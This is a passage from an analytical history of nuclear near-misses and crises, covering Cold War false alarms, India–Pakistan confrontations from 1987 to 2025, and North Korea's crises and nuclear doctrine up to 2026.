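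The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) corrects newspaper reports that someone had loaded the wrong tape. Test software had somehow moved into the live system, and NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. Kimball (2019) writes that American bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their readiness. Brown was closer to the facts, though he also had a motive to reassure the president. Carter wrote on Brown's memo that the mistake was serious and that he should have heard about it immediately, according to a note in the State Department's *National Security Policy*. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, sent a private complaint about the danger of such errors, and Washington replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable".

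The best-known story from this period comes from Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA and recalled hearing it from Brzezinski. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, and then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dated this to November 1979, but Kimball puts it on 3 June 1980. The later date fits the hour better, as the June alarm began at about 2.26 a.m. in Washington. But Gates blamed exercise tapes, which suggests November. His account is a second-hand memory and may combine more than one alarm.

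On 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, then 200 missiles 18 seconds later. SAC called NORAD, which could see no launches, but the SAC duty controller still ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The screen cleared, then showed an attack by land-based missiles, while the Pentagon's screen showed a different attack. Within minutes, all the command posts had concluded that the data were wrong, because the sensors were detecting no launches and the numbers made no sense. The duty officer at the Pentagon still called the second-level conference, so that everyone would know there was no threat. The conference triggered its own set procedures, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack.

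A faulty 46-cent computer chip caused the false alarm. To check that its lines were working, NORAD constantly sent messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly changed some of the zeros to twos. NORAD had no display of what it was sending, so its staff could not see the error. On 6 June engineers ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. The false alarm recurred, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

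Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war on either day, because people recognised the error before anyone took an irreversible step. This seems right for 1980, when there was no immediate military confrontation with Moscow. Sagan objected that the same alarm could have turned out worse during a crisis, or if a Soviet missile test had happened at the same moment. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, argued that planning to launch under attack had weakened the older safeguard of waiting for confirmation that an attack was real.

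NORAD officers told the senators that their equipment sent out false data two or three times a year. If these faults occurred at random, on average 2.5 times a year, the chance of at least one in 13 days, the length usually given for the Cuban missile crisis, would be 1 − exp(−2.5 × 13/365), or about 9 percent. The chance of a serious alarm would be much smaller, since most faults never led to an alert. But faults were common enough that no one could assume a crisis would pass without one.

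### The Soviet satellite alarm of September 1983

The most famous Soviet false alarm came at a worse time. A Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board on 1 September 1983, and the United States was about to deploy new nuclear missiles in Western Europe. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, a Soviet satellite warning system that had been in service for about a year reported a missile launch from the United States.

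Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of the bunker near Moscow that checked the satellites' warnings. The system reported one launch, then four more. Petrov reasoned that the United States would start a nuclear war with a massive attack, not with five missiles, and reported the warning as a false alarm. In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) think sunlight caused the alarm. The satellite viewed the American missile fields from a low angle so that bright reflections from the ground would not swamp its sensors. Near the autumn equinox, the sun, the satellite and a missile base in Montana lined up, and high clouds probably reflected the light like mirrors. The Soviet Union apparently began watching the same fields from a second angle the next year.

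Petrov's account is credible and his decision took courage, but they do not show that he alone prevented a war. The computer sent its alarms up the chain of command automatically, and several higher command centres would have assessed them before anyone could order a launch. Soviet forces, unlike American ones, planned mainly to retaliate after an attack had landed. A warning would at most have led to a preliminary order that made the missiles ready to receive a launch command. On this reading, no missiles would have left their silos unless nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory.

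This more comforting view calls for caution for two reasons. Forden and colleagues describe the launch arrangements of the time as unclear, and nobody can know what the leadership would have done if Petrov had confirmed the attack. Petrov's reasoning also worked only because the false attack was small. The American fault of 1980 showed thousands of missiles, and a Soviet officer facing that number would have needed another reason to doubt the warning.

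### Able Archer, November 1983

Six weeks after Petrov's alarm, NATO held Able Archer 83, a command exercise that rehearsed the move from conventional to nuclear war in Europe. Historians still disagree over whether Soviet leaders mistook it for preparations for a real attack.

Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, was the first person to suggest that Soviet officials had feared a real attack during NATO's Able Archer exercise in 1983. He reported that KGB headquarters sent an urgent telegram during the exercise about a supposed alert at American bases. He linked this fear to Project RYaN, a Soviet programme for detecting signs of a surprise attack. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which had access to secret American and British material, judged that the United States might have unintentionally put relations with Moscow on a "hair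 trigger". Researchers at the National Security Archive, in an article republished by History News Network, call the board's report the strongest evidence that the danger was real.

Soviet fighter-bombers in East Germany went on 24-hour alert with nuclear bombs loaded, according to American intelligence records released later and cited in Jones and Hoffman's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*. The National Security Archive recounts that just after the exercise, the Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, warned publicly that NATO's exercises were getting harder to tell from preparations for a real attack.

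The strongest evidence against a war scare during Able Archer 83 comes from Eastern European archives. Simon Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't* found that East German and Czechoslovak intelligence knew the exercise's script and described it as routine. A spy inside NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. The Soviet warning programme RYaN could hardly have set off a panic, because it was still a research project whose analysts did not settle their list of 292 warning signs until 1986. The Soviet leadership, which would have had to approve a first strike, discussed domestic matters at its next meeting. The Soviet alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise moved to simulated nuclear use, when a real attack would have been most likely.

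Miles also points out that nearly all accounts of the scare trace back to Gordievsky, and that nobody has found the telegram he described. Several senior Soviet officers later said they had never expected an attack. They may have wanted to look calm in retrospect, but the East German and Czechoslovak papers, which were written at the time, support them.

Miles has the stronger argument about the top leadership, since no document shows that it considered striking first. The aircraft in East Germany are harder to dismiss. Miles treats the Soviet alert measures as ordinary signalling during a large exercise, which is plausible, but bombers loaded with nuclear weapons add to the danger whatever their commanders believe. Leonard Perroots, an American intelligence officer in Europe, saw signs of the Soviet alert and advised against raising American readiness. If he had advised the opposite, each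 side might have had better reason to fear the other. The relevant Soviet military files remain closed, so the question is unsettled below the top leadership.

### The coup of 1991 and the Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 18 August 1991 a group of Soviet hardliners confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday house in Crimea and cut his communications, including the link to the briefcase he would have used to authorise a nuclear launch. The defence minister, one of the plotters, had a second briefcase, and the chief of the General Staff had a third. For about three days, outsiders could not be sure who controlled the world's largest nuclear arsenal.

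Russian officers later recalled that the heads of the air force, the navy and the missile forces had agreed not to carry out nuclear orders from the plotters. The coup had failed by then, which gave the officers a strong reason to tell the story that way. The immediate danger was probably low, because the plotters had nothing to gain from a nuclear war and the United States did not raise its alert level. Sagan feared mainly that coups would disrupt control of nuclear weapons in new nuclear states, but one of the clearest examples comes from a superpower.

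The last of the well-known alarms came after the Cold War ended. On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia in advance, but the message had not reached the radar crews. To them, the rocket resembled a missile from an American submarine, possibly one meant to blind Russian radars with a high-altitude explosion before a larger attack. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within minutes, officers could see that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

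Some accounts call this the closest the world has come to nuclear war, largely because the alarm reached a head of state. A more sceptical reading is that a single rocket was never likely to persuade Yeltsin to start a nuclear war when relations with Washington were fairly good. He was also fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya and may have welcomed the chance to look in command. The public evidence, mainly his own remarks and later interviews, does not show that he came near to ordering a launch. The incident also shows that a government can receive advance notice of a launch and fail to pass it on to the people who need it.

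### The conditions that remain

These near-misses arose from large forces on alert, decisions that had to be made within minutes, computerized warning systems, and promises to defend allies around the world. During the Cold War, only the United States and the Soviet Union had all of these on a large scale.

The forces on alert have shrunk. The United States took its bombers off constant alert in September 1991, and in 1994 the two governments agreed to stop aiming their missiles at each other, though crews can quickly retarget them. Even so, the warheads still on high alert would be enough for the largest war that the National Academies proposed modelling.

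Decision times have hardly changed because they depend on missile speed. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a submarine close to the coast can take much less. Both countries have kept the option of firing before the first warheads land. The American policy published in 2022 is to keep that option without relying on it. Russia's published nuclear policy, revised in November 2024, lists reliable data about a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies as a condition that could justify nuclear use. This is closer to launch on warning than Soviet practice in Petrov's time, so a false alarm might be more dangerous in Moscow today than in 1983, but Russia also has newer satellites and decades of experience with false signals.

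NATO has grown from 16 members in 1983 to 32 in 2026, several of them on Russia's border. The war in Ukraine has also exposed parts of Russia's nuclear forces to attack by a state without nuclear weapons. Ukrainian drones hit an early-warning radar in May 2024 and long-range bombers at several air bases in June 2025. Leaders also still signal to each other in public. In August 2025 President Trump said he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move, in response to remarks by former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev.

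Until it expired in February 2026, New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers each. Inspections had stopped in 2020, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023 while promising to respect the limits. In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to them for another year if the United States did the same, but no binding agreement followed. Either country could now add stored warheads to missiles it already has.

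The treaty never restricted alert levels, so its end does not directly make a false alarm more likely. The more immediate loss is the information the two governments shared while it was working. They exchanged data on their forces and notified each other when missiles and bombers moved, which gave each side an ordinary explanation for much of what its satellites detected. A separate 1988 agreement requires them to give notice of long-range missile tests, and Russia said in 2023 that it would keep observing it. That agreement does not cover research rockets like the one from Norway.

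## Crises between India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan have repeatedly attacked each other's territory, whereas most of the superpowers' near-misses were false alarms or standoffs. Both countries have claimed Kashmir, a mainly Muslim region in the Himalayas, since the partition of British India in 1947. A ceasefire line called the Line of Control divides the region between them. They fought wars in 1947–48, 1965 and 1971, and have had six armed crises since both tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

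The two countries want nuclear weapons for different reasons. India has the stronger conventional forces and expects to handle most threats with them. Its official policy since 2003 has been never to use nuclear weapons first, though it reserves the right to answer a chemical or biological attack with them. Pakistan has not ruled out using them first. *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* (Sood, 2026) explains that Pakistan sees nuclear weapons as an equaliser against India's stronger army and stays vague about when it would use them so that India will be more cautious.

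### Brasstacks and the crisis of 1990

In the winter of 1986–87 India held a huge military exercise, Brasstacks, in the desert near the Pakistani border. Pakistan feared it was cover for an invasion and moved its armoured reserves to where they could strike into India. India then rushed troops to the border. In early February 1987 the two governments agreed to pull back. Pakistan's president, Zia-ul-Haq, later flew to India to watch a cricket match.

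Pakistan tried to send a nuclear warning. In late January A.Q. Khan, who ran its uranium enrichment plant, told a visiting Indian journalist that Pakistan would use the bomb if its existence was threatened. According to Perkovich (2026), in *How to Assess Nuclear ‘Threats’ in the Twenty-First Century*, the journalist then spent several weeks looking for a newspaper that would pay more for the interview. It appeared in March, after the crisis was over, so it cannot have made India back down.

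The 1990 crisis grew out of an uprising in Indian Kashmir, which Pakistan supported. Both countries moved troops, and in May President George H. W. Bush sent Robert Gates, his deputy national security adviser, to urge restraint. Tensions eased within weeks. In 1993 the journalist Seymour Hersh reported in the *New Yorker* that Pakistan had put nuclear-armed aircraft on alert. The American ambassadors to both countries at the time said they had seen no evidence of this, and their military attachés had found the main tank forces away from the border. Hersh's sources may have had intelligence that the embassies lacked, but nobody has published any.

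### Kargil, 1999

In early 1999 Pakistani soldiers crossed the Line of Control near Kargil and occupied empty mountain posts. By May they were 8 to 12 kilometres inside Indian-held territory, above a road that supplies Indian troops in the far north. Pakistan said the men were Kashmiri militants. Indian intelligence learned otherwise in late May, when it intercepted phone calls between Pakistan's army chief, Pervez Musharraf, and one of his generals.

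India sent infantry up the mountains and, from late May, aircraft with orders not to cross the Line of Control. *Threading the Needle*, a study of how nuclear states use conventional force against each other, argues that India succeeded because it could win the battle without crossing the line. Bell and Macdonald likewise class Kargil as a crisis that leaders could control. But the first assault on Tololing, a key ridge, failed. India's army chief, V. P. Malik, later said that India came closest to widening the war during this period of setbacks. If the later assaults had also failed, India would have had to accept the loss of territory or attack across the line.

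On 30 May Pakistan's foreign secretary said that his country would not hesitate to use "any weapon in our arsenal". Two days later a spokesman denied that this meant nuclear weapons. The fighting continued until July, when Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, flew to Washington for help. President Clinton told him to withdraw, and Sharif agreed.

Bruce Riedel, a White House official who attended Clinton's meeting with Sharif during the Kargil conflict, later wrote that American intelligence had seen Pakistan preparing its nuclear arsenal for possible deployment, and that Sharif seemed taken aback when Clinton raised it. Musharraf contradicted this account in his memoir, where he wrote that Pakistan's nuclear capability was not yet operational in 1999 and that any talk of preparing a nuclear strike was preposterous.

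Neither Riedel nor Musharraf is a neutral witness. Riedel's account makes Clinton's diplomacy look more important, while Musharraf planned the Kargil operation and had good reason to deny that it risked a nuclear war. Analysts estimate that each country had about eight warheads at the time. Sood thinks American satellites may have picked up activity at a Pakistani missile range and an air base. Pakistan could have been preparing a strike or protecting its missiles and aircraft from an Indian attack. Some precautionary movement seems plausible, but the public evidence does not support a stronger conclusion.

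Sharif later said that Musharraf had hidden the operation from him, which Musharraf denied. If Sharif was telling the truth, Kargil is an even clearer example of Sagan's argument about military organisations than the American cases Sagan used, because the army started a war with a nuclear-armed neighbour without properly informing the prime minister.

### The standoff of 2001–02

On 13 December 2001 gunmen attacked the Indian parliament. India blamed two militant groups based in Pakistan, demanded that Pakistan hand over 20 suspects, and sent more than 500,000 troops towards the border. Pakistan mobilised in response, and nearly a million soldiers were soon facing each other.

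India planned limited attacks across the Line of Control in January 2002. In May, after militants killed more than 30 people at an army camp at Kaluchak, it planned a much larger offensive from the desert state of Rajasthan, but it carried out neither plan. According to *Threading the Needle*, India had no good way to strike quickly and stop. It lacked helicopters suited to night raids in the mountains, and its main attack forces took so long to reach the border that Pakistan's troops were ready for them. Nuclear weapons mattered too. India's national security adviser, Brajesh Mishra, later said that officials had been fairly certain Pakistan would threaten nuclear use if India crossed the border, though they doubted it would follow through.

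Pakistan's signals were mixed. General Khalid Kidwai, who oversaw its nuclear forces, told two Italian physicists in January that Pakistan might use nuclear weapons if India:

- captured a large part of its territory,
- destroyed a large part of its army or air force,
- strangled its economy, or
- caused political collapse or large-scale internal unrest.

Yusuf and Zeb (2026), in *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*, read Kidwai's list as reassurance because it ruled out nuclear use early in a war. Indian generals might have found it less reassuring, since Kidwai did not say how much territory Pakistan would have to lose before it used nuclear weapons. In late May Pakistan tested three nuclear-capable missiles within four days, but it notified India in advance. The two countries had also exchanged their annual lists of nuclear sites on 1 January, as a 1988 agreement requires.

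The standoff eased in June, after the American deputy secretary of state, Richard Armitage, got Musharraf to promise to stop militants from crossing into Indian Kashmir. India began to withdraw its troops in October. The mobilisation had cost India about $1.5 billion and caused 798 casualties, although there was no war.

Indian strategists concluded that they needed a faster way to attack. One idea, known as Cold Start, was to attack with small armoured forces before Pakistan could mobilise, without advancing far enough to provoke a nuclear response. The Indian government denied adopting it, but it gave Pakistan a justification for Nasr, a nuclear missile with a range of only 70 kilometres for use against advancing troops.

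Launchers for the Nasr, Pakistan's short-range nuclear missile, have to be fairly near the front, where Indian forces might destroy or capture them, so Pakistani commanders could feel pressure to fire early. Pakistan may hope that a small nuclear strike on Indian tanks would not escalate, but India's official doctrine promises massive retaliation for any nuclear attack, whether with battlefield or long-range weapons. Many analysts doubt that India would destroy Pakistani cities over the loss of a tank column, and if Pakistani generals share that doubt, they have less reason to hold back.

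### From Mumbai to Balakot

In November 2008 ten gunmen from the Pakistani group Lashkar-e-Taiba attacked Mumbai, and 174 people died. India decided not to retaliate by force. During the attack, a man posing as India's foreign minister called Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and threatened an imminent attack. Pakistan's military took extra precautions, and hours passed before the American secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, confirmed that the call was fake. Yusuf and Zeb identify the caller as an al-Qaeda operative in a Pakistani jail. Like the false alarms at NORAD, the call might have been more dangerous if fighting had already begun.

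Narendra Modi, who became India's prime minister in 2014, was more willing to use force. After militants killed 19 soldiers at Uri in September 2016, Indian special forces raided targets just across the Line of Control, and India publicly announced the raids. Pakistan denied that they had happened, so it did not have to respond.

On 14 February 2019 a suicide bomber killed more than 40 Indian paramilitaries at Pulwama in Kashmir. Twelve days later, Indian aircraft bombed what India called a militant training camp at Balakot. It was India's first air strike on Pakistani territory outside Kashmir since 1971. Satellite images showed little damage. The day after the strike, Pakistani aircraft fired at Indian military sites and, according to Pakistani accounts, deliberately missed by about 500 yards. They also shot down an Indian fighter, and Pakistan captured the pilot. In the confusion, Indian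 air defences shot down one of India's own helicopters.

Pakistan then announced a meeting of its National Command Authority, which controls its nuclear weapons, and a military spokesman told reporters he hoped they knew what that body was. India warned Pakistan that it would escalate unless the pilot was returned. Ajay Bisaria, then India's envoy in Islamabad, later said that Pakistan had information that India had nine missiles ready to fire.

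Mike Pompeo, then the American secretary of state, wrote that it took a few hours to convince each side that the other was not preparing for nuclear war. Sood suspects some exaggeration, and Yusuf and Zeb write that Pakistani leaders never really expected India to put nuclear warheads on its missiles. But Pompeo recalled Indian officials saying that Pakistan was preparing a nuclear attack, and Pakistan's army chief told John Bolton, the American national security adviser, that India had deployed its nuclear weapons first.

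Each government wanted the United States to restrain the other, so both had a reason to alarm Washington. Their statements are therefore poor evidence of what they believed. The crisis ended when Pakistan released the pilot on 1 March. Pakistan called this a peace gesture, while Modi told voters that his threats had forced it.

### The missile accident of March 2022

On the evening of 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile, which crashed near the Pakistani town of Mian Channu, more than 100 kilometres from the border. It had no live warhead and killed nobody. Pakistani radar operators had tracked it for about seven minutes.

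India did not warn Pakistan while the missile was in the air. Two days later it publicly blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. An inquiry then found that officers had not followed procedures, and the Indian air force dismissed three of them. A 2005 agreement requires the two countries to notify each other of ballistic missile tests, but it does not cover cruise missiles.

The accident happened at a quiet time, and Pakistan responded by protesting and demanding a joint investigation, which India refused. BrahMos is a conventional weapon, so the missile would not have caused a nuclear explosion even if it had been armed. The same accident would have been more dangerous during a crisis. When India deliberately fired BrahMos missiles at Pakistani air bases in May 2025, Pakistan would have had good reason to treat a stray one as part of the attack.

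### The fighting of May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement and called for an independent investigation. India also suspended the treaty that governs how the two countries share the Indus river system, on which Pakistan relies for much of its water. Pakistan said it would treat any diversion of its water as an act of war.

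Early on 7 May India attacked nine sites that it linked to militant groups, some of them in Pakistan's most populous province, Punjab. It told Pakistan the operation was over unless Pakistan escalated. Pakistan said the strikes had killed 31 civilians and that it had shot down five Indian aircraft. India denied those losses at the time, but the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* judges that it probably lost several aircraft. The two sides then exchanged drone and missile strikes for three nights. On 10 May, after Pakistan had attacked Indian air bases, India struck nine Pakistani airfields. A ceasefire took effect that afternoon, 87 hours after the fighting began.

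The United States almost stayed out of the war between India and Pakistan in May 2025. On 8 May Vice President J. D. Vance called it "fundamentally none of our business". The next day, after American agencies picked up signs of further escalation, Vance telephoned Prime Minister Modi, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio then spoke to both governments. Pakistan thanked President Trump for the ceasefire, while India insisted that the two countries had arranged it themselves.

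Trump said that his government had stopped what could have been "a bad nuclear war". Perkovich contrasts this with the two Carnegie Endowment papers, one by Sood and the other by Yusuf and Zeb, which he summarises as finding that neither side made a nuclear threat or thought the other had. The papers do record some lesser signals. Yusuf and Zeb write that Pakistan's prime minister called a meeting of the National Command Authority and then cancelled it at the height of the American diplomacy. Sood writes that reports of Pakistan scheduling such a meeting helped to change the American assessment, and that the defence minister, Khawaja Asif, said on 10 May that none had taken place. The Arms Control Association's *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* reports that Asif had also said in late April that Pakistan would use nuclear weapons only if there was a direct threat to its existence.

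Sood is a former Indian diplomat, and Yusuf was Pakistan's national security adviser until 2022, so they may want their countries to look responsible. But they disagree about much else in this crisis, including who was behind the Pahalgam attack, which makes their agreement about nuclear threats more convincing. Trump has not published evidence for his claim.

A crisis can be dangerous even when nobody makes a nuclear threat. One of India's targets was the Nur Khan air base, near the headquarters of the organisation that looks after Pakistan's nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association cites a *New York Times* report that this strike particularly worried American officials. The SIPRI yearbook, quoted in Pakistan Telegraph's *With approx 190 warheads, India widens nuke arsenal lead over Pakistan*, also judges that India hit air and missile bases with likely nuclear roles. India may have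 wanted only to ground Pakistan's air force, but Pakistani commanders had to decide within hours, from incomplete information, whether India was starting to destroy their nuclear arsenal. The two papers argue persuasively that no one threatened nuclear war, but they cannot rule out that a longer conflict would have led to nuclear war by mistake.

### What differs from the superpower case

Lahore, Pakistan's second-largest city, is about 25 kilometres from India. A missile from either country could reach a major city in the other within minutes, compared with about half an hour between Russia and the United States. Neither India nor Pakistan is set up to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, so a false alarm from a faulty computer chip is less of a danger than leaders misreading a real attack.

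Small groups of militants can also start a crisis. Most crises since 1998 began with an attack by a few gunmen or a single bomber, whose links to the Pakistani state were often disputed. Sood argues that Pakistan's army shelters militant groups and uses them against India. Yusuf and Zeb reject India's account of several attacks and warn that Pakistan might use force in response to attacks it blames on India. They also worry that an international terrorist group could deliberately set off a crisis. During the Cold War, no comparable group could push the United States and the Soviet Union towards war with an attack of this kind.

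For most of this period, both countries have kept their warheads apart from their missiles, and this has been the main safeguard. Yusuf and Zeb find no public evidence that Pakistan began to assemble its weapons in any of the five crises they study, which do not include Kargil. Assembly would take several steps, which would give leaders time to reconsider and other governments a chance to notice.

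India may be giving up part of that safeguard. In June 2026 SIPRI estimated that India had deployed 12 nuclear warheads, mostly on submarines, according to Gulf News' *Watchdog links deployed warheads to India’s growing submarine deterrent force*. India is also putting some of its land-based missiles in sealed canisters, which suggests that it may keep warheads on them in peacetime. India's World notes that the defence ministry has not responded to the estimate, and that a former admiral had already described a submarine patrol with nuclear missiles in 2018. An armed submarine strengthens India's second-strike force, but its crew has complete nuclear weapons and may lose contact with the government, as happened to the Soviet submarines off Cuba.

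The other big difference is that American officials helped end most of the crises in South Asia, whereas the superpowers had no stronger power to mediate between them. During the 2001–02 standoff, the two armies did not even use their existing hotline. In 2019, Modi would not take a call from his Pakistani counterpart, Imran Khan. Yusuf and Zeb argue that much of what looks like nuclear signalling is noise aimed partly at Washington.

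Outside mediation between India and Pakistan may be getting weaker. The United States has grown closer to India, making it harder for Pakistan to trust Washington as a go-between. Trump's offer to mediate over Kashmir annoyed Indian officials, according to NBR's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict*. China is an unlikely replacement because it is Pakistan's largest arms supplier and, by early Indian accounts, gave it real-time military information during the May 2025 fighting. Dawn's *Next India-Pakistan conflict may be ‘more dangerous’, analysts warn* (2026) reports that a growing number of analysts expect outside powers to have fewer chances to contain the next crisis.

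### Danger or restraint?

India and Pakistan have had six armed crises since 1998 without using a nuclear weapon, but this is much weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. If each crisis had a 1 percent chance of leading to nuclear use, the chance of getting through all six without it would be about 94 percent. If each had a 39 percent chance, the chance of getting through all six would still be about 5 percent. The number of crises alone is therefore not enough to rule out either level of risk.

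The two countries' conduct during the crises is more informative. India kept its aircraft on its own side of the Line of Control at Kargil, and in 2025 it told Pakistan which targets it had chosen and why. Pakistan ignored the 2016 raid and says it missed on purpose in 2019. These deliberate choices, often made against public pressure to do more, suggest that the chance of a deliberate nuclear strike in any one crisis has been well below 39 percent. But even a small risk adds up when crises are frequent. At the rate of crises since 1998, a 1 percent chance of a strike in each crisis would mean a chance of about 0.2 percent a year.

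The trend is less encouraging, because India's attacks have grown larger. India held back in 2008, raided the border area in 2016, bombed one site in 2019, and hit nine sites and then nine airfields in 2025. Pakistan's responses have grown too. Yusuf and Zeb point out that provocative nuclear talk declined over the same period, which may mean that both sides trust deterrence to hold. If so, the stability-instability paradox would predict larger conventional attacks. Leaders have learned from each crisis that they can go a little further than last time, but they have not learned where they would have to stop.

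After the ceasefire, Modi said that India would treat terrorism as an act of war and would not give in to "nuclear blackmail". But when a car bomb killed more than a dozen people in Delhi in November 2025, India called it terrorism and did not attack Pakistan. In *War is not an option* (Geo News, November 2026), Munir Akram, a former Pakistani ambassador to the United Nations, accused India of creating conditions that could lead to another conflict. Akram was arguing Pakistan's side, but Indian and Pakistani analysts broadly agree that the next conflict could start at a higher level of force.

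In August 2025 Pakistan announced a new army command for conventional rockets and missiles, which would let it hit back hard without using nuclear weapons. In a war, however, India might struggle to tell those missiles from nuclear-armed ones.

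## North Korea and other small or new arsenals

North Korea has about a third as many warheads as Pakistan, and its main opponent is a superpower. The Korean War ended in 1953 with an armistice but no peace treaty, and American troops have stayed in South Korea since. Seoul is about 50 kilometres from the border, within range of North Korean artillery, so North Korea could threaten enormous harm long before it had a bomb.

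### The reactor crisis of 1994

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but in 1992 inspectors found signs that it had made more plutonium than it had declared. In May 1994 it began unloading its reactor at Yongbyon, whose fuel rods, about 8,000 in all, contained enough plutonium for perhaps five or six bombs. North Korea said it would treat United Nations sanctions as an act of war.

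The American defence secretary, William Perry, had a plan for an air strike on Yongbyon but did not recommend it, because he expected North Korea to respond by attacking the South. American commanders estimated that a war would cause 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in its first 90 days. Perry wanted to send reinforcements, but this was also dangerous, because North Korean generals had seen the United States build up its forces before attacking Iraq in 1991 and might have struck before the build-up was complete.

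On 16 June President Clinton was discussing the reinforcements when former president Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang to say that Kim Il Sung, North Korea's leader, had agreed to freeze the programme. Under a deal signed in October, North Korea was to receive fuel oil and two power reactors in return. The deal collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium, partly with technology bought from A.Q. Khan. In 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty, the only withdrawal ever, according to NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types*. It tested its first bomb in 2006.

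### The attacks of 2010

In March 2010, an explosion sank the South Korean warship *Cheonan* and killed 46 sailors. Investigators led by South Korea blamed a North Korean torpedo, but North Korea denied responsibility. That November, North Korean artillery shelled the island of Yeonpyeong, killing two marines and two civilians.

South Korea returned fire at Yeonpyeong but did not escalate further. Robert Gates, by then the American defence secretary, wrote in his memoir that South Korea's original plans for retaliation had seemed "disproportionately aggressive", and that American leaders spent days urging restraint by telephone. This is one side's account, but it shows the United States trying to hold back an ally that might have drawn it into a war. South Korea later gave its commanders more freedom to hit back, including at the headquarters behind an attack, so a similar incident could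 now escalate faster.

Both attacks took place near a disputed sea border. North Korea's 2026 constitution does not specify where that border runs. PISM's *Prospects for North Korea's foreign policy* identifies this omission as a possible cause of further clashes.

### The threats of 2017 and the Hawaii alert

In 2017 North Korea tested its first intercontinental missiles and what it called a hydrogen bomb. President Trump threatened "fire and fury", and North Korea said it was considering firing four missiles into the sea near Guam, an American island with a large air base. In August Trump's defence secretary and secretary of state wrote that they had no interest in overthrowing North Korea's government. In September Trump told the United Nations that the United States might have to "totally destroy" the country, which left North Korean officials to guess which statement was American policy.

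The journalist Bob Woodward later reported that a senior North Korean official had warned through intermediaries in December 2017 that North Korea would take an evacuation of American civilians from South Korea as a sign of an imminent attack. An evacuation meant to protect civilians could therefore have started a war, much as Perry's reinforcements could have in 1994.

At 8.07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, people in Hawaii received a phone alert saying that a ballistic missile was heading for the islands and that this was not a drill. A supervisor at the state's emergency agency had started an unannounced exercise during a change of shift. The recorded message for the exercise included the words "this is not a drill", and an employee who thought the attack was real sent the public alert. The agency learned within minutes that there had been no launch, but it had no correction ready and took 38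 minutes to send one to people's phones, much longer than a missile from North Korea would have taken to arrive.

Baum and colleagues include the Hawaii alert in their dataset of incidents that might have threatened to turn into nuclear war. It was much less dangerous than the NORAD alarms of 1979 and 1980, because the mistake was in a civilian system and the military's sensors showed nothing. The greater danger may have been that North Korea's leaders would mistake the public alarm for preparation for an American attack, though there is no evidence that they did. North Korea has no known satellites that can detect a missile launch, so it has to judge American intentions partly from news reports and visible preparations.

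Tensions eased within weeks, and Trump met Kim Jong Un, Kim Il Sung's grandson, in Singapore in June 2018. Their talks broke down in Hanoi the following February.

### Doctrine and arsenal up to 2026

North Korea has loosened its rules for using nuclear weapons. A 2013 law, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons and Missile Programs* (2026), reserved the final order for the supreme commander, Kim Jong Un, and allowed use to repel or retaliate for an attack by a hostile nuclear state. A September 2022 law also allowed use if North Korea judged that a nuclear or non-nuclear attack on its leadership was imminent, or if it needed to stop a war from dragging on.

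The 2022 law also covers attacks on North Korea's leadership. If an enemy endangers the command system, a nuclear strike is to follow "automatically and immediately". Fox News presented this clause as part of the 2026 constitutional changes, but the wording dates from 2022. "Automatically" probably means that officers would carry out a prearranged plan, since North Korea has not described any machine that could launch missiles by itself.

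The 2026 constitution also allows Kim to delegate the authority to use nuclear weapons to the state's nuclear command organisation. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026) calls this North Korea's first mention of delegation. *Quick Take* (2026), from 38 North, a website that specialises in North Korea, suggests that the change only publicises existing plans. That seems more likely, because the 2022 clause would not work unless someone could give the order after Kim's death. Babel's *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike* links the change to the American seizure of Venezuela's president and the killing of Iran's supreme leader, both in early 2026. Those events may have encouraged Kim to advertise the policy, but they cannot explain its origin.

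North Korea is also building weapons for use in a regional war. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, in *North Korean nuclear weapons, 2024* (2024), think a small warhead called the Hwasan-31 is meant to give Kim options short of an all-out nuclear attack. 38 North's *North Korea’s Nuclear Doctrine* (2026) argues that the arsenal's purpose has shifted from keeping the regime alive to coercing its neighbours and fighting a war. The new weapons could serve either purpose, since a government that fears invasion would also want a way to stop an advancing army.

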